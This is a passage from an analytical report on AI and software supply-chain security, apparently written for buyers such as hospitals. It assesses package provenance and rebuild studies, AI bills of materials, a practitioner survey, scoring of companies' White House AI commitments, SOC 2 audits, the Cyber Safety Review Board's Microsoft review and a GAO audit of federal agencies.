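| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |

Even the figures in the last column make the registries look better than they are, because Solarin and colleagues left out packages with no link to public source code. Depending on the registry, 15% to 42% of packages lacked a valid link.

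A mismatch is poor evidence of tampering. The researchers traced the causes for 134 packages, 61% of which were different versions of build tools, or files that the project's automated release steps had added or changed. One package differed because its developers had used version 3.2.3 of a tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6. If nearly half of finished npm rebuilds fail to match, a company that investigated every mismatch would spend much of its time on differences like these. AI training rules out checking a build by repeating it, but outsiders can't reliably do this for many ordinary packages either.

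Packages with provenance matched much more often than those without. On npm, the rates were about 53% and 27%. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with provenance but ignored the provenance record, the share that matched on npm fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Using the record helped most on PyPI, where it raised the share by 3.6 points, while on RubyGems it lowered the share slightly.

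Careful projects adopt provenance, and they were already easier to rebuild. A buyer can reasonably treat a provenance record as a sign of a well-run project. It would probably be a weaker sign if customers required every supplier to publish one, because suppliers could add the record without changing the rest of their release process.

Provenance records can also name the wrong source. In some projects, an automated step edits the code, saves a new version and publishes it, while the record names the version that started the process. The record is genuine, but an outsider who follows it finds code slightly different from what was published. Of the 185 causes Solarin and colleagues identified, 11 were source mismatches.

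### Publishing a record and checking it

Provenance protects buyers only if something on their side checks it. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Such a drop may mean that an attacker uploaded the release with a stolen password. Santos-Grueiro searched GitHub in September 2026 and found 4,516 public repositories, belonging to 2,645 owners, that had turned the setting on. The search doesn't cover private projects, so the share of all users can't be calculated from this count, but it is small for a registry as large as npm.

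Of those repositories, 37.1% exempt some releases from the check, often with good reason. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the setting on, 16 failed. Fourteen of those failures came from one release of the semver package, a legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023. A survey that asked whether teams verify provenance would not distinguish teams that exempt one release after reading about it from teams that exempt any release that fails the check, since both would answer yes.

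In any case, the check could have applied to only 289 (17.5%) of the 1,654 npm packages that attackers hit between April 2023 and September 2026, because the others had no earlier evidence for a malicious release to fall short of. A few large campaigns dominate that count, so Santos-Grueiro gives a range of 6.5% to 43.9%.

Waiting before installing new releases seems to work better. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials, most of them on npm. They stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. This supports PyPI's advice to wait three days, although the sample includes only detected attacks. Since version 11, pnpm waits one day by default, but it still accepts a newer release if no older one fits. This default probably reaches many more projects than the provenance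 setting, because developers don't have to know it exists.

### Bills of materials

Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub*, searched 26,823 mostly popular open source repositories in April 2025 for bills of materials that developers had made for a practical purpose, such as checking security or licences. They therefore excluded test files and examples. They found qualifying bills of materials in 152 repositories, just under 0.6%.

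The figure covers only published lists. Companies may well give others to customers privately, so it is a poor guide to how many exist. The sample is a better guide to format. Of its 620 files, 336 used SPDX, but none used version 3.0, which added fields for AI models and datasets and had been out for a year.

The files' average quality score was 7.07 out of 10. The scoring tool checks whether a list has the right fields in the right format, but it doesn't detect components the developer left out. Even an accurate list may go unread. Novikov and colleagues checked the listed components against public databases and found 2,202 distinct known flaws. Some may be harmless in these programs, and the files don't show whether anyone had checked.

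Erfan and colleagues generated their own bills of materials for AI models. They ran a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool copies what it can find on each model's page into a CycloneDX file. Every file contained all the required fields, but fields on the model's limitations, safety risks and environmental effects were weak or missing.

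The 100% mainly reflects the generator, because the required fields cover little more than the file's basic structure and the model's identity. A vendor could run the same tool on its model in a few minutes and tell the hospital that its AI bill of materials is complete, meaning that it has every required field, but the hospital would learn almost nothing beyond what is on the model's public page.

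### How a standard for these lists came about

The required part is small partly because the people who write such standards decided it had to be. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they and others added AI models and datasets to SPDX. The working group was open to anyone, began in 2021 and met online for an hour a week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, only 20 of whom had attended more than six.

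The group started from 103 possible fields and kept 36. A field qualified only if it served the purpose of the list, there was a way to express it, and the group agreed it was necessary. Five fields for models and six for datasets became compulsory. Early drafts required far more, and practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed information. For bias, the group settled for one field in which developers enter the biases they know about, rather than trying to list every form bias can take.

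The group also changed the text in response to outsiders. It replaced free text with structured values after someone at a conference in Vancouver asked whether software could search the energy figures. During a year-long public consultation, people proposed 20 changes and the group accepted 16.

Rajbahadur and colleagues are frank about what got in the way:

- Much of the information doesn't exist in usable form. Even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, don't fully disclose where their pictures came from.
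- A complete list for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes, which would be impractical to store and keep current.
- Contributors left when their employers' priorities changed, sometimes with important work unfinished. The group set up a rotating core team with the power to decide.
- Participants argued over adding, dropping and rewording fields, often for vague or narrow reasons.

For a buyer, the most serious obstacle is that many of the standard's fields can't be filled automatically from public sources. A team at a large software company tried out the standard between June and September 2024 and could fill 40% of the fields for other companies' models this way. Someone would have to find the rest by hand or ask the developer, who may not know.

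The paper's case for the standard rests on whether it has fields for the information that people need, and it mostly does. By the group's own analysis, the fields cover 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the EU's AI Act requires when developers register high-risk systems. But those fields can be left empty. In one of ten interviews with practitioners outside the group, an engineer at a startup said that "we usually deprioritize documentation". The admission is probably true, since people seldom invent such things, but the researchers found the ten practitioners through their own contacts, so the interviews don't show how common the practice is.

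### What practitioners say about visibility and responsibility

One of the few surveys specifically about AI supply chains has a similar weakness. The innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations and held a workshop in September 2025 with 17 people from ten. Their report, *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), says that 78% of survey respondents had limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain and 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

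Those percentages represent 14 and five of the 18 respondents. The respondents weren't a random sample, since all of them had agreed to take part in research on AI security. Even if they had been, the true share with poor visibility could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to 91%. Their organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, Lloyds Banking Group, BAE Systems and the Oxford centre itself. Some organisations supplied more than one respondent, so the percentages can't be read as shares of organisations.

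Survey answers about security tend to overstate good practice, because people like to report that they follow it and may not know where their colleagues don't. An admission of poor visibility is therefore more believable than a claim of good visibility. These respondents probably know more about the subject than most. IT staff at an ordinary hospital are unlikely to see further up the supply chain than specialists at Microsoft and BAE Systems, so the real situation could be worse than 78%.

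The workshop findings are more useful than the percentages. Plexal and GCSCC report that many systems rely on open source data, models and libraries whose origin nobody tracks. When a developer hires outside firms to label its training data, errors become hard to trace once the model has been trained on them.

Plexal and GCSCC identify 11 "grey zones" of responsibility, where control is divided or unclear. One is the build pipeline, which several teams or vendors may maintain jointly. The workshop took place six months before the attack on LiteLLM's pipeline. Joint projects between public and private organisations are another, because the partners share data or models without agreeing who manages the risk. Plexal and GCSCC conclude that AI providers and their customers currently share little responsibility for risk. They don't measure how often a grey zone leads to harm, and their list mixes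 participants' views with desk research, so it is most useful as a set of questions to put to a supplier.

### How 80% can mean nothing

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a chat assistant, and 80 of them say in a survey that they assess their suppliers. All 80 are telling the truth, because each has sent its vendor a questionnaire and read the vendor's ISO 27001 certificate.

The vendors all rent their models from other companies, which are two tiers down from the hospitals. One of these companies hosts models for every vendor in the example and fetches the newest version of each software package whenever it rebuilds its service. No hospital has examined this host. The survey result is still 80%, but the 80 hospitals that assess suppliers are as exposed to a malicious package as the 20 that don't.

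Now suppose that 40 of the 80 hospitals also ask their vendor how it checks its own suppliers. If half of their vendors have examined the host, and half of those examinations covered how the host fetches packages, ten hospitals have a vendor that knows about the weakness. The survey result would still be 80%.

The figure can also mislead in the other direction. If just one of those vendors persuades the host to pin its packages, all 100 hospitals are safer, including the 20 that assess nobody.

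A survey could get more accurate results by asking each hospital to name which of its suppliers' suppliers could expose its data or stop its service, and to give the date when anyone last examined them. Many hospitals probably could not answer.

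## How outside researchers have scored companies' commitments

Surveys depend on what people know and are willing to admit. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a company's promises with what it has published. The most detailed study of this kind, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues presented the final version in October 2025.

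Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments were to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on models, research risks to society, and use AI on major public problems.

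### From eight promises to 30 questions

The White House text contains no test of whether a company has kept a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and took the wording of each from the text. They asked all 30 about each of the 16 companies, which gave 480 answers.

1. They collected each company's own documents, such as technical reports, security policies and blog posts.
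2. For each of the 480 answers, they also had Perplexity, an AI search service, look for further documents, and read what it found.
3. Two of the four researchers scored every answer independently, and each gave a source and a quotation.
4. Where the two disagreed, all four discussed the answer and agreed on a final score.

A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described, and zero if the researchers found no evidence or too little. They ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, as well as anything published after 31 December 2024. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

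Wang and colleagues defend these rules as fair because each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. This control also lets a company raise its score by publishing a web page about something it was already doing.

Eight of the companies had published accounts of their progress, and the paper compares these with their scores. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but not for sharing, which they took to mean passing on information that isn't public. Salesforce said it paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. The paper describes no replies from the companies to their scores.

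### The scores, and which version to use

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The overall average differs between versions of the paper, and sometimes within one version.

| Version | Average, all commitments | Average, model weight security |
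|---|---|---|
| Earlier full version, main text | 52.3% | 16.7% |
| Summary on the publisher's website | 52% | 17% |
| Final version, summary | 54% | 17% |
| Final version, main text | 53.3% | 22.9% |

The best figure for the overall average is 53.3%, or 256 of the 480 possible points, from the main text of the final version. The earlier figure of 52.3% is 251 points, so the researchers seem to have changed only about five answers. The 54% in the final summary matches neither figure and may be a mistake.

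The change in the weight security average is larger and has a likely explanation. In the earlier version's table of scores, 11 of the 16 companies got zero for this commitment. The other five got eight of 15 possible points, or 53.3%. Apart from rounding, this matches the average of about 54% implied by the 17% average for all 16 companies (17 × 16 ÷ 5).

| Company | Security measures for weights | Programme against insider threats | Access limited to staff who need it | Score |
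|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Found | Not found | Not found | 33% |
| Anthropic | Found | Found | Not found | 67% |
| Google | Not found | Not found | Found | 33% |
| Microsoft | Found | Not found | Found | 67% |
| OpenAI | Found | Not found | Found | 67% |

The data analysis company Palantir is one of the 11 companies with a zero in that table. But in the detailed evidence for each company, Wang and colleagues give Palantir all three points by default, because as far as they know it doesn't develop frontier models. With its other eight points, that makes 11 out of 48, which matches the 22.9% in the final version. But the final version still lists Palantir among the zeros and states that no company got full marks.

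Either average is defensible. For a buyer, 17% is more informative, because Palantir's three points don't describe anything that Palantir does to protect weights.

### How the scoring rules affect the totals

Other companies besides Palantir also got points for things that don't apply to them. Eight companies got all four points for marking AI-generated content because their flagship models don't produce audio or images, so at least 32 of the 256 points awarded were automatic. Leaving those questions out for those eight companies lowers the overall average to 50% (224 of 448).

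The scoring was not as generous on weight security, except for Palantir. The commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI had published the weights of the flagship models on which they were scored, so nobody would need to steal them. These four companies should still protect a model until they release it, but their zeros are less worrying than a zero for a company that sells access to a model whose weights it keeps secret.

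The scoring rules were also strict about flaw reporting. Under the White House text, a company can either set up a new reward scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one. Wang and colleagues scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one got 50%, even though on a plain reading it had kept the promise. Five companies got 50%, and giving them all full marks would raise the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

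The weighting also affects the scores. Public reporting has seven indicators and flaw reporting has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much in a company's total. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average in the earlier version would be 48% instead of 52%.

These choices are all reasonable, or at least defensible, and Wang and colleagues published their scores and reasons so that others could choose differently. But the choices move the average by a few points in either direction, so the gap between 52% and 54% is too small to tell us much.

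Small gaps between companies are equally unreliable. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are each one answer behind the company above them. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (75.6%), which the researchers call substantial agreement. If each had awarded points to a random half of the answers, they would have agreed on about 50%, so their actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They disagreed on about seven answers per company. Discussing these disagreements probably improved the final scores, but another team could easily have ranked the top four differently.

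The top six companies averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership helped companies earn two of the points for sharing information, but those two points are worth only 6.7 percentage points, so they explain only a small part of the gap of almost 34.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Even if this gap is real, it doesn't show that the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues think the earlier signatories scored higher because their practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a company could score well without having done anything new. To measure any change, someone would have had to score the same companies before they signed.

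### Suppliers are missing from the rubric

None of the 30 indicators covers how a company chooses, checks or monitors its suppliers, because the researchers based them on the White House text, which doesn't cover this either.

Among the scored commitments, weight security is the closest match to supply chain security, but its scoring criteria exclude most of the relevant practices. According to Wang and colleagues, general good practice in cloud security or cyber security doesn't earn the point for protecting weights. Restricting access to data and code doesn't count towards the point for limiting access, because data and code are different assets from weights. The evidence for Anthropic cites SLSA, the specification for build records, but a company gets no point simply for using SLSA.

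The company that hosts the model for the hospital's assistant could pin all its software packages, keep its publishing keys out of its build pipeline, record where its training data came from and check the firmware on its accelerators. If it published all this but didn't mention its weights, it would score zero for weight security. A rival that kept its weights in a locked-down environment but installed new package versions on the day they were released could score two of the three points.

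The rubric is right to treat these separately, because protecting weights is meant to prevent theft. If a thief copies the host's model, the host loses a valuable asset and others may misuse the model, but the hospital's assistant keeps working. The hospital has more to fear from an altered model, a poisoned dataset or a leak of conversations. The measures overlap somewhat, since someone who can't access the weights can't alter them either.

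OpenAI had the highest score, but in May 2026 malware from the TanStack packages infected two of its employees' devices. OpenAI could have kept every White House commitment and still been exposed, because none of them covers the software packages that a company installs.

### What a zero means

A company could score zero for weight security because it has no safeguard or because it has not disclosed the one it has. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

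Nvidia and Salesforce, for example, both sell services that help customers detect insider threats, but both scored zero for insider threats because they don't clearly state that they use such services to protect their own AI systems. It would be odd if neither did. OpenAI also scored zero, although the researchers cite an article about it hiring someone to investigate its own employees. That suggests OpenAI was at least building a programme, but the scoring rules don't allow the researchers to count it.

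How much a company's silence reveals depends on how often companies with a safeguard talk about it. Take 100 companies, 60 of which have a programme against insider threats:

- If only six of the 60 mention it in public, 94 companies are silent, and 54 of those have a programme. A silent company has a 57% chance of having one, almost the same as the 60% a buyer would have assumed without looking.
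- If 54 of the 60 mention it, 46 companies are silent, and only six of those have a programme. The chance falls to 13%.

The researchers found an insider threat programme for only one of the 16 companies, Anthropic. These are large technology companies, so others probably have such a programme but have not disclosed it. A zero is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks one. By contrast, all 16 published their models' capabilities, so a buyer would have good reason to ask why another company had not.

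Flaw reporting is closer to the second case. A company that pays outsiders to report flaws has to tell them about the reward, or nobody will send in a report. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, which probably means they had no reward scheme for their AI systems, unless the researchers missed a page describing one. Wang and colleagues found these low scores especially surprising for the same reason.

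The 17% score for weight security is therefore best read as a minimum. The researchers asked three questions about each of 16 companies and found a public statement in eight of the 48 cases. If those statements are true, the companies have between 17% and 100% of these safeguards in place. Reporting "eight found, 40 unknown" would be clearer than counting the unknown cases as zeros and taking an average.

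A point can also mislead, because it is based on the company's own statement. The researchers didn't inspect offices or access logs, and they didn't claim to. They also gave credit for useful steps even when the company's other actions undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

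### Should companies publish more about their security?

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret. If the model host published the names of the people who can use its signing keys, criminals would know whom to bribe or trick. If it published which scanner runs in its build pipeline, attackers who had broken into that scanner would know the host was worth attacking. Even a list of suppliers can help an attacker look for the weakest one.

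A specific public statement can become the basis of a deception case if it turns out to be false, so a company's lawyers will tend to prefer a vague one. If researchers give points for published policies, companies may also put their effort into publishing policies instead of improving security.

Wang and colleagues note that each of the three weight security indicators was met by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it has an insider threat programme, and OpenAI described the service that controls access to its sensitive resources. The other companies could probably disclose as much without helping anyone steal their weights. The researchers accept that disclosing everything about how weights are protected could make them less secure, but the rubric requires far less.

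Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Supply chains don't fully meet this principle, because they depend on people and on software with undiscovered flaws, but it is still a useful test. If a host's security would fail once outsiders learned that it reviews its suppliers every year, the review was providing little protection.

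I would draw the line roughly where a fact stops helping buyers and starts helping attackers choose a target. The host can safely publish which standard it requires from firmware suppliers, what share of their contracts include it, and who last checked and when. It should withhold the names of key holders, its network layout and any unfixed flaws. Whether to publish supplier names is harder to decide. Many cloud companies already list the firms that process customers' data for them, apparently without much harm, but a list of every firmware and software supplier would reveal much more.

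A buyer can put more trust in a specific statement, such as "38 of our 40 firmware suppliers have signed this clause", than in a promise of strong standards, partly because a false number would expose the company to legal risk.

### The alliance members that signed both promises

Five members of the Trusted Tech Alliance, or their parent companies, also signed the White House commitments. The table gives their overall scores from the final version and their scores for three relevant commitments from the earlier version.

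| Company | Overall | Model weight security | Rewards for reporting flaws | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 100% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% | 86% |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Average | 68% | 40% | 60% | 83% |

These five companies scored higher than the signatories as a whole, both overall and on securing model weights. They were considerably better at reporting on their models than at describing how they protect them. Companies published least on the kind of subject that the alliance's supplier promise covers.

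The scores are a baseline at most. The cut-off came more than 13 months before the alliance's launch, so they can't reflect anything members did because of the alliance. The other 11 members never made the White House commitments, and questions about model weights would make little sense for some of them, such as Ericsson or ASML.

The Trusted Tech Alliance describes its members' practices as clear and verifiable, so members should not object in principle to outsiders scoring them. Researchers could follow the same procedure, but missing definitions would become a problem much sooner. The White House text at least mentions insider threat programmes and access limits. An Alliance member that scored low on "strong global security standards" could reply that it had meant a different standard.

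Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, all of which apply here. First, each commitment should state what evidence would be enough to show that a company has kept it. Second, commitments should differ according to a company's place in the supply chain. The White House tried this in its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, where Meta and Microsoft took on different duties. Third, companies should report publicly on what they have done, for instance six months after signing. If the alliance had adopted that schedule, its founding members' first reports would have been due in August 2026.

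### Averages that hide poor security

The Krach Institute's Global Trusted Tech Standard scores companies against the institute's idea of a trustworthy company rather than against promises they made.

Security makes up a similar share of the total score in both schemes. Five of the White House rubric's 30 indicators cover security (three for model weights and two for flaw reporting), or 16.7% of the total, compared with 15% under the institute's standard. A company that failed all five but passed everything else would score 83.3%, the same as OpenAI's actual score. Under the institute's standard, a company that failed only on security could still score 85.

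Complete failure is an extreme case, but the same problem affects more ordinary ones. Suppose two companies offer to host the model for the hospital's assistant, and an assessor gives them these scores under the institute's four headings:

| Heading | Weight | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology governance | 35% | 95 | 80 |
| Legal matters | 25% | 95 | 80 |
| Transparency | 25% | 95 | 80 |
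| Security and responsibility | 15% | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100% | 83.75 | 80 |

Company A ranks higher, although the hospital would almost certainly be safer with company B. If company A raised its security score from 20 to 100, its total would rise by only 12 points. It could gain a third of that by raising its scores under the other three headings from 95 to 100, which might take little more than better paperwork.

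A minimum score for each heading would solve most of this. With a minimum of 60, company A would fail until it improved its security, however good its governance was. The institute already has eight disqualifying conditions that good scores can't offset, but a company could avoid all of them, including being on a sanctions list, without ever checking a supplier.

The choice of conditions reflects the institute's outlook. It is named after Keith Krach, who as a US under secretary of state led the Clean Network, a 2020 campaign to keep Huawei and other Chinese companies out of telecoms networks. People with that background will naturally ask who controls a company before asking how it manages its signing keys. Both matter to a hospital, but they need to be assessed separately because a single score can't measure both.

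Wang and colleagues reported that two assessors working separately reached the same answer 75.6% of the time. Without a figure like this, nobody can tell whether a company that scores 84 is really better than one that scores 80. A buyer would learn more from it than from the endorsements the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy cited when it announced its standard with "the Backing of Dozens of Visionary Leaders".

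### Other ways to assess companies

The White House study used a method borrowed from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators. Two of the study's four authors also worked on the index. According to Wang and colleagues, the index covers the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, as well as the model's properties and its use. Because it covers those inputs, the index is closer to supply chains than the White House rubric is.

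But the index measures openness rather than security, so a developer could get full credit for describing a poisoned dataset. Its scores are most useful to a buyer who needs information for a bill of materials, because an open developer is more likely to be able to supply it.

In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments about their progress a year after they signed, and all but Inflection replied. She found evidence of progress on testing models, marking AI-generated content and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding reports of flaws and public reporting. Wang and colleagues largely agree with her findings but note that she had only the companies' brief replies to work with.

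Outsiders who question a company directly, instead of only reading its documents, can choose the subject. A journalist or a hospital can ask how the company checks its firmware suppliers even if no commitment mentions them. A refusal to answer is also slightly more informative than finding nothing on the company's website, because the company has at least had to consider the question. But companies have little reason to volunteer bad news, and outsiders can rarely check the replies.

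There is some evidence that scoring companies is useful, though not that it improves security. The non-profit Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecoms companies since 2015 on how they treat users' rights. Kogen (2024) studied the 2018 edition of its index through internal documents and interviews, including with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that study, the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information that strengthened their position. The same could happen with supplier security, but only if campaigners or large customers care enough to use the scores.

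### A scorecard for supplier promises

Researchers could score the alliance's members on their supplier promise without waiting for them to define its terms. They could check whether each company has published the details the promise omits, such as the name of the standard and the share of supplier contracts that include it.

The White House study suggests some changes to the scoring. Researchers should record "doesn't apply" and "no public information" separately, so that Palantir's lack of models and Nvidia's lack of public information aren't scored the same way. They should publish the result for each question without a total, which would have avoided the confusion over 52%, 53% and 54%. They should also send each company its draft result and publish the reply, so that a company with an undisclosed safeguard has an easy opportunity to disclose it.

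Most of the first results would probably be "no public information". They would still be worth publishing, because a member would find it awkward to leave the same blank a year later when its competitors had filled theirs in. At least some of these questions require a number or a name, so a company couldn't answer them with another statement of principle.

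## What audits, certificates and government inspections show

An auditor can read a company's supplier contracts, which outsiders can't, and choose which ones to check. She can also compare the list of staff allowed to sign firmware with the log of who signed it, and watch an engineer carry out the signing procedure. Audits are therefore the most direct evidence about private systems, provided that the company gives the auditor access to the relevant records and systems.

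### What limits a certificate

The company being audited usually decides what the audit covers. An ISO 27001 certificate applies only to the services, sites and teams it names, so a company with ten products can certify one and still truthfully call itself certified. The company also writes a document that lists the security controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out others. Buyers can often learn more from this document than from the certificate, but they have to ask for it.

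Auditors rarely check everything within the scope. Suppose the company that hosts the hospital's model changed its software 400 times last year, and 20 of those changes skipped the required second review. An auditor who tests 25 changes at random has about a 27% chance of missing all 20. If only one change skipped the review, she has a 94% chance of missing it. Sampling therefore works well for finding frequent failures but often misses rare ones, and a single unreviewed change may be enough for an attacker.

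The audited company also normally chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor with a reputation for failing clients may struggle to attract any. Professional rules discourage leniency, because an accounting firm can lose its licence for signing a false report. The accusation against Delve, which the company denied, concerned an extreme form of this conflict of interest. The sample firmware clause for alliance members avoids part of the problem by having the customer appoint the supplier's assessor, though this would get expensive if every customer did it.

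### Reading a cloud audit report

Many cloud services offer customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which an accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it. Suppose the hospital's vendor gets one from its model host. The contents of this example are invented, but real reports cover the same topics.

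The report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and the vendor reads it in December. The auditor has not tested anything from the five months since then. The host can offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but that is a self-declaration.

The report covers the host's model-serving service in two data centres. It excludes the cluster where the host trains its models, so the auditor didn't check who could alter the training data. A SOC 2 report must cover security, and the host chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. This host added confidentiality but left out availability, so the vendor learns very little about continuity of service.

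The host runs its service on another company's cloud platform. Its report uses the "carve-out" method, so the auditor left the platform's controls out of her tests and listed what the host assumes the platform does, such as guarding the server rooms. The vendor therefore needs the platform's own report as well, which will probably carve out other companies in turn. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor would have tested the platform's controls too, but the platform would have had to cooperate. The host's report also lists duties that fall on customers, such as cancelling the access keys of staff who leave. If the vendor fails to do this, the host's controls won't make up for it.

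The most useful pages are the auditor's tests and their results:

| Control | What the auditor tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The host removes leavers' access within 24 hours | 25 of 130 leavers | Two kept access, for nine and 31 days |
| A second engineer reviews every software change | 25 of 400 changes | No exceptions |
| The host reviews its critical suppliers every year | All 12 suppliers | One review missing |

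Two of the 25 leavers sampled had their access removed late, which suggests about ten late removals among all 130. The host replies that none of the people concerned logged in, but the auditor's opinion doesn't normally cover such replies. She still gives an "unqualified" opinion, which means she thinks the controls worked well enough overall. A buyer who reads only the opinion would miss both exceptions.

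The table also has no row for pinned package versions, the safeguard that LiteLLM lacked. The auditor tests the controls the host has described, and the host never claimed to pin its packages.

### The inspection of Microsoft

In 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email in Microsoft's cloud, including that of senior US officials. The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) shows that an inspector can find much more than a reader of public documents can.

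The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. They used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should not have worked for business email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to. The attackers got into mailboxes at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

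Microsoft should have retired the key in March 2021. The board learned that the company had been replacing its consumer keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys and lacked safeguards that other cloud providers had. The State Department discovered the theft because it paid for more detailed logs, which customers on cheaper plans did not get, and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access.

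The US Cyber Safety Review Board judged that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors.

Microsoft had given a quite different account in a detailed public post in September 2023, saying that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a system saves when it fails. That November, Microsoft admitted to the board that this was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Researchers who score companies on public documents would probably have given the September post full marks, because it was specific and technical and seemed frank.

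Certification did not reveal the problem either. Microsoft's cloud services held ISO 27001 certificates and US government security approvals during the years when the key should have been out of use. The auditors may well have done their work properly, since sampling tends to miss a lapse like one old key. The sample firmware clause has a similar gap, because it limits who may use a signing key and requires a log but sets no date for retiring the key.

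The board had no power to compel evidence, and it never established how the attackers got the key. It examined one company after a failure, and its comparison with other providers relied largely on what those providers told it, so the report is much stronger evidence about Microsoft than about the other providers.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Joyce (2024), a member of the review board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he has seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve its foundations. His view carries more weight than the company's own, but it is an impression rather than the result of a second inspection. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the people who knew the case best could no longer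 carry one out.

### The audit of 23 agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at buyers instead of suppliers. For GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020), its auditors compared 23 civilian agencies with seven basic practices for managing technology suppliers:

- putting a senior official in charge
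- writing an agency-wide strategy
- having a way to identify and document the agency's supply chains
- having a process for assessing risks across the agency
- having a process for reviewing a supplier before buying
- setting security requirements for suppliers
- having procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products before using them.

Fourteen of the 23 agencies had fully implemented none of the seven practices, and no agency had implemented all of them. Six agencies had implemented the most common practice, and no other practice was in place at more than three. GAO made 145 recommendations.

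Government policy had required the agencies to manage these risks since 2016, and NIST had published the first edition of its supply chain manual in 2015. Several agencies told GAO that they were waiting for further guidance from a new federal council. Someone who read only the policy would have concluded that all 23 agencies had a programme.

GAO's test was also fairly easy to pass. Most of the seven practices require a plan, a process or a person in charge, so an agency could have passed without rejecting a supplier. The failures are therefore more informative than passes would have been, because an agency that has no way to identify its suppliers can hardly be checking them.

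GAO published the audit on 15 December 2020, two days after the SolarWinds attack became public. Agencies that followed all seven practices would probably still have installed the malicious update, because it came from SolarWinds with a genuine signature, but they might have found out sooner where the software was running.

*Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, GAO's May 2021 testimony to Congress, reported that no agency had yet fully carried out its recommendations. In 2023 GAO assessed the Defense Department against the same seven practices and found that it had fully implemented four and partly implemented three. GAO also credited the department with helping small businesses protect their supply chains. The Defense Department was not among the 23 civilian agencies GAO originally assessed and has far more money and staff, so its better result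 doesn't show that those agencies had improved.

Neither inspector depended on fees from the organisation it inspected, which is a large advantage over certification. But government inspections are rare, and the public versions of their reports are incomplete. GAO removed details that agencies considered sensitive, so an agency's suppliers could not see its full results.

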